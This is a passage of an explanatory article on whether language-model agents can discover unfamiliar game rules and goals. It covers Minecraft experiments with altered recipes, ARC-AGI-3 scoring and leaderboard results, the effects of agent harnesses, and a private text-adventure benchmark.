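ADAM works out which items an action requires by elimination. It starts a fresh copy of the game with every item it has seen so far, performs the action several times, and records which items disappear and which appear. It uses GPT-4 to guess from these records which items the action requires, then repeats the action with one of those items missing. If the action still works, that item isn't required.

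The comparison exaggerates ADAM's advantage. ADAM was given the ingredients for its trials, while Voyager had to collect everything by playing. Voyager also received error messages listing missing ingredients, and Yu and Lu left these messages unchanged even where they no longer matched the altered recipes. Some of Voyager's failures may therefore come from incorrect error messages rather than from relying on the recipes it remembered.

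In a cleaner test, they ran the agent with different language models and counted how many of 35 recipes it worked out. Training Llama 2 70B on the normal recipes raised its count from 23 to 27 in the normal game. With altered recipes, the trained version got 15 and the untrained one 16, so memorising recipes didn't help once they changed. GPT-4 Turbo got all 35 with both sets of recipes.

In *Experience-based Knowledge Correction for Robust Planning in Minecraft*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested their agent, XENON, in a text version of Minecraft. The agent chose whether to mine, craft or smelt an item and learned only whether it had succeeded. The researchers changed the ingredients, the required actions, or both. With the largest changes, the agent's initial knowledge was enough to obtain 9 of the goal items instead of 16.

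The table shows the percentage of 67 items for which the agent had the exact recipe after 3,000 steps, at the largest level of change. This measures the agent's knowledge rather than its success at a task.

| What corrects the agent's knowledge | Normal rules | Ingredients altered | Actions altered | Both altered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| XENON's program | 97 | 97 | 97 | 97 |
| The program for ingredients, the language model for actions | 93 | 93 | 12 | 12 |
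| The language model for ingredients, the program for actions | 57 | 30 | 57 | 29 |
| Nothing | 46 | 13 | 19 | 11 |

XENON's program counts successes and failures for each item and action, and stops offering the language model any action that keeps failing. If mining, crafting and smelting all fail, it treats the ingredients as wrong and replaces them with those of similarly named items it has already obtained. After several failed revisions, it tries a supply of every item that has served as an ingredient. A single success then reveals the exact recipe, because the agent can see which items the game used up.

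The language model was bad at correcting itself, but it was a small one, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and current models might do far better. The program's near-perfect score also depended on the text game, where the agent could always carry out any action it chose. In ordinary Minecraft, where another network controlled the character from the screen, XENON obtained its goal items 79% of the time when the researchers supplied the correct recipes and 54% when it had to learn them. For items made with redstone, a mineral used in machinery, success fell from 75% with supplied recipes to 0% without them. The controller couldn't gather the large supplies the trial-and-error method required, so the agent never learned those recipes.

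Both experiments show that an agent can replace wrong knowledge with what it observes. But the agent got feedback after every action and usually had to correct one recipe at a time, which is much easier than discovering an unknown chain of steps from a reward at the end.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, also leaves out the instructions and the goal. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The model learns from the official prompt that it is playing a game and has to win, but not what counts as winning. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the designers avoided words, numbers, familiar symbols and similarities to existing games. A player needs only basic ideas, such as that objects persist and can block one another.

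Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The first level is easy enough that random actions sometimes solve it. The designers checked that a million steps of random play didn't solve any later level. Finishing a level is therefore a sparse reward, though each level is also a milestone within the game.

The score depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with people seeing the game for the first time. If the human baseline for a level, roughly the median among players who finished it, is h actions and the agent takes a, the level's score is

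min(1.15, (h/a)²)

An agent that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. The game's score is a weighted average of the level scores, in which level 1 counts once, level 2 twice and so on. In a six-level game, an agent that finishes only the first three levels at the human pace scores (1 + 2 + 3)/21, or about 29%, and finishing them faster can't raise that score.

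The official test also stops an agent once it has used five times as many actions as a human on a level. A policy trained from scratch during the test would run out of actions long before it had collected enough rewards to learn from.

The foundation publishes 25 games as a demonstration. It keeps 55 harder ones for testing commercial models and another 55 for its competition. The official scores below, mostly from ARC Prize's *Results* page, come from hidden games.

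| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 99.95% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.46% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% |

The May score comes from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. There is now direct evidence that Gemini 4 Argon, the model that killed the dragon, can work out the goal of a short game it has never seen. Smaller models are still far behind. Inkling 2 Small scored 2.55% in November, though it scored 96.5% on ARC Prize's first set of puzzles, which require no exploration.

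GPT-6's result depended heavily on memory. With the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes for itself, GPT-6 Astra scored at most 62.7%. ARC Prize reports that it reached 99.9% with a harness that also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. According to Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*, GPT-6.2 also had a harness of this kind when it scored 100%. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* describes a similar jump for GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games, from 13.3% to 38.3%. Memory helps because an agent that forgets what it has tried explores almost as badly as one that guesses. The extra memory contains no hints about the games, so the higher scores are still good evidence of discovery.

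With this memory, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The baseline is demanding because it leaves out players who never finished the level. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

The scores below 1% in spring probably understated what models could discover. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes text versions of five of the public games, which removed the grid but kept as much of the logic as possible. Gemini 3.1 Pro finished every level of all five, although its official score on ARC-AGI-3 was 0.40%. The text games were rough copies, and the official games are harder and penalise wasted actions. Still, much of the early difficulty seems to have come from seeing and spatial reasoning rather than working out an unknown goal.

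The later scores may overstate general ability. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 had become public, so it could have trained the model on similar puzzles. Such training wouldn't reveal a hidden game's rules, but it could teach a model how to approach games of this type. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 only tied with Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3.

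Agents can learn a new game without reinforcement learning during the test, though earlier reinforcement learning may have helped them. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry that scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard with an open model on a single graphics card. The agent tests guesses about the rules with a few actions at a time and writes confirmed and rejected guesses to files. The network's weights do not change during test games. One version used weights that Frieder had trained by reinforcement learning, but not on the test games.

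### Another score of 99.95%

In September 2026, the developers of Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit for building agents, announced that Claude Opus 5 had also scored 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3. This matches GPT-6's official score, but the tests were different. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* mentions 25 games, the number in the public set.

The harness turned each grid into text and saved every move to a log. Opus 5 could search the log, write and run scripts, and plan several moves at once. It wrote 734 scripts across the 25 games. The announcement attributes the difference between this result and Opus 5's official 30.16% to the harness. But the official score, which ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) confirms, comes from harder, hidden games, so the comparison doesn't isolate the harness's effect.

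Public games are also a poor test of discovery, because a developer can study them while building a harness. As an extreme example, the foundation showed that a harness that replays human solutions scores 100%. It also found that a harness could raise Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game and leave it at 0% on another. By the end of July, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* listed three other systems at 99% or more on the public games. Developers report these scores themselves, and the foundation doesn't normally verify them. The Strands result shows that Opus 5 can solve the public games with good tools, but scores on hidden games are much better evidence of performance on unfamiliar ones.

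### An unpublished text adventure

A private game, even a much smaller one, avoids the problem of public solutions. Derek James built a text adventure with ten rooms, in which the player has to find three keys and open a final door. He began testing successive models on it in April 2026, and Claude Opus 5 was the first to finish, in August, according to *My Text-Based Adventure Benchmark Cracked by Claude Opus 5*.

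The hardest puzzle is a crank that turns a room elsewhere in the dungeon. The player hears grinding but has to walk away from the crank to see what changed. James's harness makes the model consider, before every action, which move would give it the most information about its current hypotheses. Afterwards it can revise, discard or confirm them. It also maintains a map of the rooms and a diagram of what causes what.

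Opus 5 first guessed that the crank turned the entrance hall, but it checked and found no change. It then guessed, also wrongly, that the crank opened a lock in another room. On the way back, it noticed a newly open passage and worked out what the crank did. It later formed three wrong hypotheses about a magnifying glass before solving that puzzle. It finished the game in 76 turns, while a perfect game takes 48.

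James checked that no hints had leaked to the model, and the wrong guesses make simple recall unlikely. But this was one successful run, and James had adjusted the harness the night before. There was no comparison without the hypothesis step, so it isn't clear how much that step helped. The puzzles also use objects common in text adventures, such as keys and lanterns.

### Minutes instead of days

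ARC-AGI-3 weakens the claim that language-model agents can complete a chain of steps only if somebody has already described it. In a short game, the agents can guess the goal, test the guess, and succeed without having received any reward in that game. After the first level, they also have an example of a win.

But these games give feedback quickly. ARC-AGI-3's games involve no chance and are designed so that people can finish one in about twenty minutes. In the text adventure, disproving a guess about the crank took a few turns. The Gemini team needed 27 hours to kill the dragon even though its agents knew the route.

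A wrong guess wastes much more time in a game of that length. A player who had never heard of an Eye of Ender and had collected 100 kinds of items would have 4,950 pairs to try, and no particular reason to travel to the Nether for one of the ingredients. After making an eye, the player would still have to discover that it leads to a stronghold, and might spend hours searching in the wrong dimension.

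No published test appears to combine unfamiliar rules with a task as long as killing the dragon. The policy that Cornelisse trained from scratch in Craftax comes closest in some respects, since it learned a fairly long game with no prior knowledge, but it had milestone rewards and 20 billion steps of practice. Researchers could create a better test by extending altered recipes to the Nether and the End. They could change what opens each portal and what eyes of ender are made from, then give a team like Gemini's the same single instruction to kill the dragon.
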